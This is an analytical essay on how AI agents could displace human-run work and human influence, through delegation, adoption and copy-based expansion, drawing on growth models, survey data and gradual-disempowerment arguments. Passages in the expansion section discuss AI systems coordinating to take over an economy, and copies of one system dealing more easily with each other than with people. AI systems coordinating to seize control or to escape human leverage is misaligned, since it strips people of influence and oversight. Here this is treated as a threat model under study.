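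The counterpart in accounting would be clients who will only use human-run offices. Agents could then multiply without taking these clients, and human-run work would continue as long as the offices gained such clients faster than they delegated the work to agents.

### Tool use

Tool use leaves activity human-run, so it has no separate term in the equations and instead raises h. For example, a bookkeeper with better software can serve more clients, so human-run activity grows faster and a − h + c falls.

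In the case with expansion only, a is 1.03, h is 0.03, and agents reach half of all activity in 4.6 years. If tools raise h to 0.53, the difference between a and h halves, and agents take 9.2 years. If tools raise h to 1.03, the agents' share stays at 1%. But if offices also delegate at c = 0.1, agents still reach half in about 46 years. To hold the share steady, human-run activity would have to outgrow agent-run activity by enough to offset the delegated work.

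Tools also help when resources are short. Raising b_H from 0.13 to 0.63 slows the decline, so that human-run activity halves about every 16 years. The decline ends only if the renewal rate of human-run activity reaches that of the agents. The same improvement in AI may raise both rates. If it adds equally to a and h, the curve for the agents' share doesn't change.

Tool use could also lead to delegation, in which case c wouldn't stay fixed while h rose. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who use no AI, use it to complement their own skill, or use it as a substitute. In pairwise competition, either way of using AI beats using none. But a population that uses AI as a complement can't keep out people who use it as a substitute. Complementary use resembles tool use, and substitution is closer to delegation. The model's payoffs are assumed, so it shows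 how tool use could be unstable but doesn't show that offices will give it up.

### Weak assumptions

Constant rates are unrealistic, but the ratio A/H depends only on the average of a − h + c over time, so two years at 0.5 and two at 1.5 have the same effect as four years at 1. Peterka uses this kind of averaging to explain why market shares follow regular curves. One exception was synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort to support it pushed the data off the curve.

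The average has to include disasters, which can matter a great deal for agents that are copies of one another. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that AI systems with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once. Suppose agent-run activity doubles in four years out of five and loses 95% in the fifth. Because growth compounds, the average has to be taken over the logarithms of the yearly multipliers, which gives about −0.045. The activity therefore shrinks by more than 4% a year in the long run, even though the average yearly multiplier is 1.61.

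The rates may also depend on how much agents do and how they behave. Lo and Zhao model the human population instead of human-run work. In their equations, AI systems that provide a service to people raise human population growth, and those that use everything for their own replication lower it. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI can outgrow humans without their help, both populations keep growing only if a minimum share of AI behaviour is helpful. Below that share, the human population declines to zero. The minimum is one half when help and harm are equally strong and their effect has no ceiling. These effects are also assumptions, not estimates from data, but they show that h could rise or fall as agents spread.

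The model also treats all activity as one kind of work, so a forecast can be badly wrong even when the curve has fit the data so far. Suppose there are two equally large kinds of accounting work, and agents do 1% of each. Offices delegate routine bookkeeping at c = 2 and disputes with the tax authority at c = 0.1, and nothing else grows. After 4.6 years, agents do 99% of the bookkeeping and under 2% of the disputes, or about half of the total. Their share would also be about half if there were a single kind of work with a sum of 1. After 9.2 years, agents would do 99% of that single kind of work, but they do only about 51% of the total when there are two kinds.

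People may have no influence over agent-run activity even if it descends from human-run work. With delegation only, 99% of agent-run activity descends from work that people once ran, but the equations don't model who can still direct it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) identifies two sources of human leverage over AI: what the AI needs from people, and the losses people can impose on it if bargaining fails. People don't gain either kind of leverage just because an activity descends from work they once ran.

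## Adoption: how human influence can last or shrink when people take up AI

People who hand work over to AI agents might keep most of their influence, or they might lose it while every institution they know keeps operating.

### What adopters keep

Adoption gives good reason for optimism. A business owner who delegates bookkeeping to AI agents chooses which jobs to cut, which agents to use and what instructions to give them. The business keeps its name and clients, and the owner can cancel the contract if the agents do badly. Foragers could not control whether farmers cleared the next valley. If an economy changes through many such decisions by owners, each of whom expects to gain, many people should end up better off, and those who dislike the result can go back to their old arrangements.

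*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. An office where agents make every decision today would not meet the second condition if it could return to human bookkeeping next spring.

But the right to go back can become too expensive to use. Suppose the office's 400 clients pay $1,500 a year each, and its five staff cost $350,000. Leaving aside rent and other costs, the owner keeps $250,000. Agents would do the same work for $50,000, so the owner delegates and for a while keeps $550,000. Then the other offices in town do the same and compete on price until the fee is $900. The owner now takes in $360,000 and keeps $310,000, which is still more than before delegating. But going back to the staff would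 leave only $10,000. A similar office that never delegated would also be left with $10,000, because it would have to match the $900 fee to keep its clients.

In this example the owner and the clients gain, while the five bookkeepers lose their jobs without having chosen anything.

### Why institutions have served people

The best-known argument that adoption could end badly comes from Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human work and thought. They call voting and buying explicit influence, and the systems' dependence on human work and thought implicit influence.

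In the economy, the implicit kind works through wages. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms need workers, workers spend their pay, and firms therefore make what workers want. For example, the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee mostly want to earn a living, and the customer pays for it with wages from their own work.

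States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to follow orders.

The protection is weaker for culture. Beliefs and customs have depended on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Many harmful beliefs have survived anyway, but there was a limit to how much damage they could do and still spread.

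Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than voting, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, the evidence for it is indirect. The closest case is the oil-funded rentier state. Norway is a reason for caution, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need their taxes or their work.

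### What delegation and competition change

AI could then remove the need for people. A person using a calculator still had to know which sum to do. If an agent can decide that too, the employer may not need the person. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens, and an automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. Once AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other, a belief can keep spreading even if it harms the people who hold it.

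AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. A website that earns money from attention already profits from material its users later regret reading. With AI, it can test many more versions and find the ones that keep users reading longest.

People who see this coming may still put themselves at a disadvantage by holding back. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't, as in the accounting example, and states face similar pressure from military rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it lets them close deals faster. A human-run office could then lose customers even if its work were just as good. Employment law adds to the pressure because an employer must pay social security contributions and a minimum wage for a bookkeeper but has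 few equivalent duties for an agent.

This pressure varies greatly between institutions. Clients can take their accounts to another office, but a defendant can't move a criminal case to a cheaper court, and a parliament that kept its own researchers would not lose voters to a more automated parliament in a neighbouring country. For public bodies, the argument has to rely on budgets, convenience and rivalry between states, which are real pressures but leave more room for choice.

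### How losses in one system reach the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to make up for people's losses in another moves the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state more than before, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would have less to withhold if its leaders stopped listening. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content also has more power over what they read.

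Wealth can also buy influence elsewhere. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies have similar reasons to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. But many governments later taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising for them, so governments can also restrain wealthy industries. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the links between systems can either protect people or harm them. Their conclusion therefore depends on people losing influence in several systems at about the same time. They expect this because AI offers companies, governments and individuals similar advantages, so all of them have reasons to rely on people less.

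*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how a government could lose the ability to object. Each visible crisis draws analysts and money away from long-term work until nobody is left who can check what the AI systems recommend. Elections and budgets continue, but the decisions happen elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulation, giving people ways to contest decisions delays the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These numbers come from assumed equations, so they illustrate the idea but don't predict how long any real safeguard would last.

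### Richer, but no longer needed

Adoption can lead to both relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might share in a growing economy through investments or public payments while a rising part of all activity serves the AI systems' own operations, such as building more computing centres. The loss would become absolute if the AI systems outbid people for resources, or if suppliers stopped making things that only people need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that thinking could be cheap while resources are scarce, so a family might have excellent tutors and endless films but struggle to heat its home.

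An example shows how one degree could turn into the other. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people receive 60 in wages and 40 from property. Decades later it produces 1,000. Wages have fallen to 50, but people receive another 200 from investments and public payments. They have two and a half times as much as before but only a quarter of the total, which is relative disempowerment. Only 50 of their 250 units now come from work that somebody needs, and the other 200 depend on property rights and the law holding. If those other payments stopped, people would have half of what they started with, and it would buy even less if land or energy had become more expensive.

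Wages could rise at first even if Kulveit and colleagues are right. They include a simplified wage curve, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete. This makes their argument hard to test early, because rising wages would also fit a much more optimistic account.

Adopting AI therefore differs from adopting farming, because an organisation can survive the change while the people in it lose their say. A ministry that takes up AI agents can keep its name, building and legal powers, and all its work can have a human lineage, even if neither its officials nor the public can change what it does. Such a ministry could leave people with less influence than a new agent-run firm whose customers are free to leave.

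### How far adoption has gone

Most surveys measure whether people use AI, which doesn't show who makes the operating decisions. The polling company Gallup has asked US employees the same questions throughout 2026. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports the February results, from 23,717 employees, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the August results.

| US employees who say that | February 2026 | August 2026 |
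|---|---|---|
| they use AI at work daily | 13% | 16% |
| they use it at least a few times a week | 28% | 32% |
| they use it at least a few times a year | 50% | 53% |
| their organisation has integrated AI | 41% | 49% |

The last row is a share of employees, so a company with 10,000 staff counts far more than an accounting office with five. The share of firms using AI could be quite different. Use also varies by industry. In August, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in every other industry.

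*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of use in a larger survey of 38,375 US adults, conducted in the summer. Of the workers surveyed, 55% did not use AI for work even once a month. The benefit was very uneven, with the 9% who said AI saved them eight hours a week or more accounting for over half of all the hours saved.

Most of this adoption looks like tool use. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in how much they collaborated or in their mental effort. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* likewise finds that AI benefits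 individual tasks much more than wider workplace systems.

Surveys of employees will miss some delegation, though, because people who lost their jobs to AI are no longer there to answer. If an employer handed a whole department to agents and dismissed the staff, the remaining employees might truthfully report that their own work had hardly changed.

Records from the agents themselves come closer to measuring delegation. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's system for coding and other computer work. Codex can open files, run commands and carry out tasks with many steps, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. More than 10% of users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The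 share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Johnston and colleagues describe this as delegating tasks, which is narrower than delegation as defined here. A lawyer who asks an agent to compare 200 contracts has handed over a long task but may still decide what the comparison is for and what to tell the client. The output figures have the same limitation. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text a month as in November 2025, but that increase doesn't show how much of the text anyone read or relied on. OpenAI staff and paid contractors also helped write the study, and OpenAI's own employees are not typical users.

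OpenAI also estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from the company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

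These are the clearest figures on agents working without help, but they cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers give agents only the tasks that suit them, 46% of those tasks could be a small part of all research. An agent that watches a training run and judges whether something has gone wrong is making operating decisions, at least until it calls someone. The person who decides which model to train, and whether to continue after a warning, also makes operating decisions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

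An earlier OpenAI report from September supports that description. The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, noted that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* says that by mid-August the company's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures how long agents ran, so a researcher could reach it by leaving about three agents running all day and still make every important choice.

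### When a tool starts to decide

Tool use can also become delegation without anybody choosing it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI system that can only give advice. The system has no direct power, but it gains power over events as its user stops questioning its advice, and its answers influence how soon that happens. A safety check before launch might show that no single answer could do much harm, but it would miss this change because the user's trust grows after launch.

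A bookkeeper might reverse one in five of the software's classifications in January and one in 200 by December. The software may have improved, or the bookkeeper may have stopped checking. The owner could find out by slipping 20 wrong classifications into the list and counting how many the bookkeeper catches. If the bookkeeper catches only two, rather than 18, they have handed the decisions to the software, even though the office never agreed to delegate them.

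This weakens one advantage of adoption. Delegation needs somebody's consent, but an owner who buys a tool may have agreed only to get advice from it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking such changes across an economy by measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The surveys above don't measure either of these.

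### Does slow adoption keep people in charge?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity. Inventors may move quickly, but firms have to redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators, so the effects take decades and people remain in control. On this view, Kulveit and colleagues overestimate how soon AI could make human work unnecessary.

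The Gallup figures give this some support. Between February and August, the share of employees using AI at least a few times a week rose from 28% to 32%. If that share followed the same S-shaped curve as in the model, it would take about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%, a little longer than oxygen furnaces took to replace open-hearth steelmaking. Rounding alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 9 to 15 years. The figures also mostly cover tool use. Delegation could spread more slowly because firms have to trust the agents more, or faster because it saves them more money.

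The difficulty of some work may also limit delegation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appeared in August 2026 on the website associated with the normal-technology view. In its experiment, researchers with two unpublished AI papers wrote down the papers' main questions, and leading agents tried to answer them with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The post argues that agents do well when success is easy to check, while open-ended research requires them to abandon bad ideas and try unusual ones. Two papers are a small sample, and limits like this can disappear quickly. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

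A slow transition helps because it gives people time to learn new work, change laws and notice mistakes. But the argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on speed, since they describe people losing influence through many small steps, with no sudden jump in what AI can do. The stronger part of the normal-technology view is that people may remain necessary. If clients, courts and insurers still require a human accountant who can refuse to sign, that accountant keeps some power even if agents do nearly all of the other work.

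### Would people let it happen?

Many people would probably resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that becomes disempowered with hardly any opposition. Their account contains many processes that make the loss worse and almost none that slow it. Workers have resisted new machines before. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

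People also respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could lead to protests, laws or conflict that change how AI develops before it reaches the feared level. Jedlička calls such a disruption a social singularity, to distinguish it from the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI itself transforms everything.

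Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of worker protection than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies. A single political decision can fix a technology's course for a long time, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

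They reply that a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses force as agents learn to do the same work. Riots may fail too if AI helps a government predict and suppress them. And a country that holds back on AI could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the places where people have the least say. Because of the same competitive pressure, they regard compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue mainly as ways to gain time. The more profit such a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it.

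People might also fail to notice what they were losing. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that workers notice unemployment and voters can notice that their votes no longer matter, but that a change in culture alters what people want. If AI systems slowly shaped those wants, the result could feel like an ordinary change of taste. This is possible but very hard to test. People who protest have evidently noticed the change, while people who don't may have missed it, as Sahoo's theory predicts, or may simply be content.

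Jedlička's own evidence is also mixed. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and crushing a revolt can strengthen those already in power. Some people would defend AI because their jobs depend on it or because they have grown attached to it. In one study Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and offers no method for predicting one. The critique is convincing against the claim that decline will be smooth and inevitable, but disempowerment remains one of several possible outcomes. Workers who resist while their employers still need them have far more bargaining power than workers who wait.

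### Agents that do what people want

Perhaps none of this would matter if the agents were aligned, meaning they reliably did what the people they served wanted. A good manager delegates to capable staff without losing control of the business. If an agent understood its owner's wishes better than any employee could, delegation might even increase the owner's influence.

An AI agent aligned with one person can preserve that person's influence while reducing everyone else's. A business owner's agent would have no duty to the bookkeepers the owner dismissed, and a loyal agent in a police force would make its commander more powerful whatever the public wanted.

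Kulveit and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even if each agent serves its owner perfectly. Suppose every accounting office in town tells its agents to keep costs down. Each agent sensibly advises against training apprentices, since another office could hire them away. Twenty years later the last experienced accountant retires, and nobody in town can check the agents' work, an outcome every owner would have preferred to avoid.

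Aligned agents could also help solve such problems. They might warn the owners early and negotiate an agreement for each office to train two apprentices. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with faster competition. Such delegates could work well for the owners, who all have something to offer one another, provided new agent-run firms didn't undercut them. The dismissed bookkeepers are in a weaker position, because if the offices no longer need bookkeepers, even highly skilled agents can get them little more than the law already requires.

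## Expansion: whether copied agents can outgrow human-run activity

Expansion depends on agents being cheap to copy. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first machine with human mental abilities might cost billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Companies would train a few machines intensively and copy the best. Hanson was thinking of scanned brains, but the same reasoning applies to any mind that runs as software.

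Copies can also earn the money for more copies. Suppose the hardware for one agent costs $10,000, and the agent brings in $15,000 a year in fees and costs $5,000 a year to run. A firm that spends the whole surplus on hardware can double its agents every year. If competition then halves the fees, the surplus drops to $2,500 and the number of agents grows by only 25% a year. Expansion therefore slows itself down unless hardware also gets cheaper or investors put up the money. AI companies are buying a lot of computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

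### What machine workers do to wages

Machines can raise wages as well as lower them. Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape with a rising sea, where machines do the tasks under water and people do those on dry land. The sea rises as machines get cheaper or more capable. People whose tasks are flooded have to compete with machines, while people whose tasks stay dry may earn more, because cheap machine work makes their own work more valuable. When machines mass-produced cars in the 1920s, pay rose for car designers and fell for saddle makers. The gains have mostly outweighed the losses so far, but Hanson warned that the sea could reach a wide plateau, where slightly cheaper or more capable machines would take over a huge number of tasks.

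Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper, worked this out with a standard growth model. With his example numbers, output is

Y = T · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · C^0.02

T is the general level of technology. L is labour, which includes both human workers and the machine workers that can replace them. C is the ordinary computers that help people work, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.25%.

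At first machine workers are too expensive to buy, and wages rise with output per person. Investors start buying them when the yearly cost of a machine worker falls to a human wage. From then on wages can't stay above that cost, because investors would buy more machines. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so a wage of $40,000 would fall to $1,250 in ten years.

Growth, meanwhile, becomes about ten times as fast. In the example, technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices fall at a continuous rate of about 0.35. Before machine workers appear, the economy's growth rate is

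(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 0.043

and afterwards it is

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45

The numerator adds the sources of growth, and the denominator accounts for the extra capital that a larger economy builds. Labour's 0.25 multiplies the slow growth of the human population in the first formula, but in the second it multiplies the rate at which computer prices fall, because companies can now buy labour at those prices. Output grows at 0.45 a year while pay per worker falls at 0.35, so the number of machine workers grows at about 0.8 a year and doubles roughly every ten months.

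People could still get richer in this economy if they kept a fixed share of its capital. Wages could also recover if customers insisted on human service for some things. When Hanson gave human labour a weight of 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubled every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rose as the economy grew.

He called his numbers conservative, but the model leaves out much of what might slow the expansion of agents. In the model, companies get machine workers as soon as they pay for them, and the machines never wear out.

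### How many copies could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes written before today's agents existed, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI system could run. He imagined that around 2036 a company develops a system that can do anything a remote worker can do. Training it takes 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky added that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and so reach billions.

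The result is one uncertain number divided by another. If training took a thousandth as much computing and running each copy still took the same amount, there would be 300,000 copies, about the number of people who work at one very large company.

AI has also developed differently from the scenario, in that companies began running agents in large numbers before any system could do every remote job. In the Epoch AI article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI alone had enough computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. They also point out that nobody can double the human population in a year, whereas companies have doubled their stock of AI chips.

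01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, a rough estimate of 6.8 million digital employees worldwide. Each works 40 hours a week and produces 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 57.6 million a month.

The number of AI workers that existing chips can run depends on the kind of work and on how a worker is defined. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran one large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as when an agent works through a large set of files, they could generate only 500 million. If each agent generates 100 tokens a second, the chips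 could run 200 million agents in the first case and 5 million in the second.

### Firms made of copies

In *AGI is still 30 years away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI could be and too little about what a firm could do with many copies. Human firms lose good teams when members leave or grow old, and new recruits dilute the culture. A firm staffed entirely by AI could copy a whole team, including skills nobody has written down.

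Patel compares this to evolution, which needs variation, selection and accurate copying. Firms already vary, and markets select among them, but nobody can copy a successful firm exactly. If agents made that possible, a bookkeeping firm that did well in one town could open in fifty others the following week. Patel also imagines a chief executive whose copies review every change to the company's software and answer every customer, so the firm follows one plan however large it gets.

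Patel was talking to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel has invested in the company. Erdil added that a company could train its agents to pursue its goals, while an employer can only choose among applicants. Doubling a company's chips could also more than double the work its agents do, because the company could train a better model as well as run more copies.

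All of this assumes that agents can already do the whole job. Copying is also less useful when the original is wrong. If the first bookkeeping firm misunderstands a sales tax rule, the other fifty will too.

### Whether a separate AI economy would form

Some people who expect AI to take over picture an AI economy growing alongside the human one until it has more physical power. Erdil and Besiroglu saw no reason for a separate economy, because they thought AI systems would do much better using existing suppliers and markets than starting again on an island.

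Patel replied that joining an economy doesn't rule out taking it over. The Spanish relied on local labour to mine silver in the Americas, and the East India Company relied on Indian labour and at first only traded, yet both ended up ruling.

Erdil accepted that AI would eventually do most of the work, and that AI systems could probably take over if they somehow agreed to. He doubted they would agree, because they would have grown within existing laws and norms, and breaking those has drawbacks. If they already received almost all the income, they would gain little by seizing the rest. He also thought AI systems might not act as one group, just as young people don't. Patel thought copies of the same system might find it easier to deal with one another than with people.

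Expansion can happen within the existing economy. A new firm staffed by copied agents can rent rooms on the same street as the old accounting office, use the same bank, file returns with the same tax authority, and take all of the old office's clients. Erdil's picture of AI growing inside existing markets is therefore compatible with replacement by expansion, even if he is right to doubt a violent takeover.

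### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Tobias Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, agents can replace any worker, and firms can get more of them by buying computing hardware. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^0.35 · (T · (N + ωU))^0.65

K is physical capital, T is technology, N is the number of human workers, U is the number of agents, and ω is the number of people one agent is worth, from 1 to 10. Tool World uses the same equation without the agents. In both worlds, research improves T, but ideas get harder to find. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while an agent can do research by itself and counts as at least one researcher.

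In Sytsma's model, the number of agents depends on the amount of computing hardware. Each year the economy invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in more hardware, while the price of computing falls by 15%. After a date between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help increase their own number, so it can grow faster than the amount of hardware. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities.

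| Scenario | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. A minority of runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, it would be only about 1.7 times the size after twenty years.

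Agent World's lead is partly built into the model, as Sytsma says, because the human population limits growth in Tool World. Tool World still came out ahead in about 2% of the runs, where agents were inefficient and computing was scarce. The result depended most on how many agents a unit of computing could support. Sytsma could only narrow that number to a thousandfold range, so the average growth rate is much less certain than reporting it to two digits implies.

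Hanson's 45% growth is much higher than Sytsma's mainly because Hanson assumes investors buy as many machine workers as are profitable, while Sytsma caps the share of output that goes into computing. Sytsma also assumes that the price of computing falls about half as fast as it does in Hanson's model.

Sytsma also assumed that agents are safe and do what people want, that the change causes no social disruption, and that energy sets no separate limit. The model doesn't show who receives the income, or whether the agents work for old firms or new ones, so Agent World could come about through delegation, expansion or both. The report is more useful for showing why companies and governments have a strong reason to hurry. At the median, getting self-multiplying agents a year sooner is worth about 60% of one year's output.

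### Chips and electricity

The number of agents can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is still far faster than any human workforce has grown.

Growth in raw computing power understates growth in the amount of agent work chips can do. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model and the agent's working context from memory, so memory speed often limits long tasks. The index described in Epoch AI's *AI chips* therefore includes memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

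Demand may be growing faster still. In May, Epoch estimated that the supply of tokens from a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. It expected a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models, especially for long agentic tasks, and to push everyday users towards smaller ones. An agent-run firm would be affected more than a bookkeeper who uses AI to read receipts, so a shortage could slow expansion while people kept using AI as a tool. The effect might not last, because smaller models are quickly catching up with what the best ones can do now.

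Chips also need power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate from January that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year with no gain in efficiency, the chips would need more than 150 gigawatts three years later. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the real increase should be smaller. The testing company Artificial Analysis now measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt, which is more useful for judging how many agents a given power supply could support.

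Limits on power might not protect people, though, since agent-run firms could outbid them for electricity.

### Physical work and reliability

Software agents can't do physical work such as repairing a boiler or lifting a patient. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that if AI took over only the work people can do from a computer, the economy would double in size in the most conservative case and grow more than tenfold in an optimistic one. The range is wide because nobody knows how well extra remote work could make up for a shortage of physical work. More planning and design can help a building company, for example, but only up to a point, because it still needs people to lay bricks.

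Physical work would then limit total output and might raise bricklayers' wages, until robots could do it too. That limit would do little to protect an accounting office, where almost all the work is done on a computer.

Reliability is a more immediate problem for a firm with no human staff. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake. Agents can improve those odds by checking their own work, but they can only correct mistakes they recognise. In an established firm that delegates work to agents, an experienced accountant may still catch the rest. A new firm made entirely of agents has to pay somebody to catch them or let clients find them.

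Erdil also warned against treating a job as a single task. Booking flights, for example, is a small part of a travel agent's work. When he spoke, AI systems could not book a flight properly. They have improved greatly since then, but the difference between a task and a job still matters, because OpenAI's agents succeed three times as often at one kind of research task as at another, and a firm has to handle the tasks agents do badly as well as those they do well.

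### Customers when wages fall

Firms also need customers, and most customers depend on wages. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers do the fishing and harvesting with the owners' nets and ladders. Each owner wants no more than 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over all the work, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

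Imas then gives a numerical example. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Workers receive 60% of all income, so on average people spend 62% of what they earn. There is also baseline spending of 38 that doesn't depend on income. Output is therefore

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts the workers' share to 5% and prices by 30%. The average rate of spending drops to 23.5%. Baseline spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, and output becomes

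40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

The economy shrinks by almost half even though it could produce much more than before.

Imas doubts this will happen because wages would have to fall extremely far, people have always found new things to want, and governments would probably act before output fell. But he thinks weak demand could slow growth.

The need for customers may also protect people less than the island story suggests, because owners could spend their money on more machines instead of fish. In a version of the model that includes investment, Imas found that investment would have to rise from 15% to more than 50% of output to keep the economy at its old size. He considers that unrealistic unless there are many more opportunities for profitable investment. But an economy that was building chips, power stations and robots to run more agents might have many such opportunities, and it could keep growing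 while selling less to people.

### Why capacity is not activity

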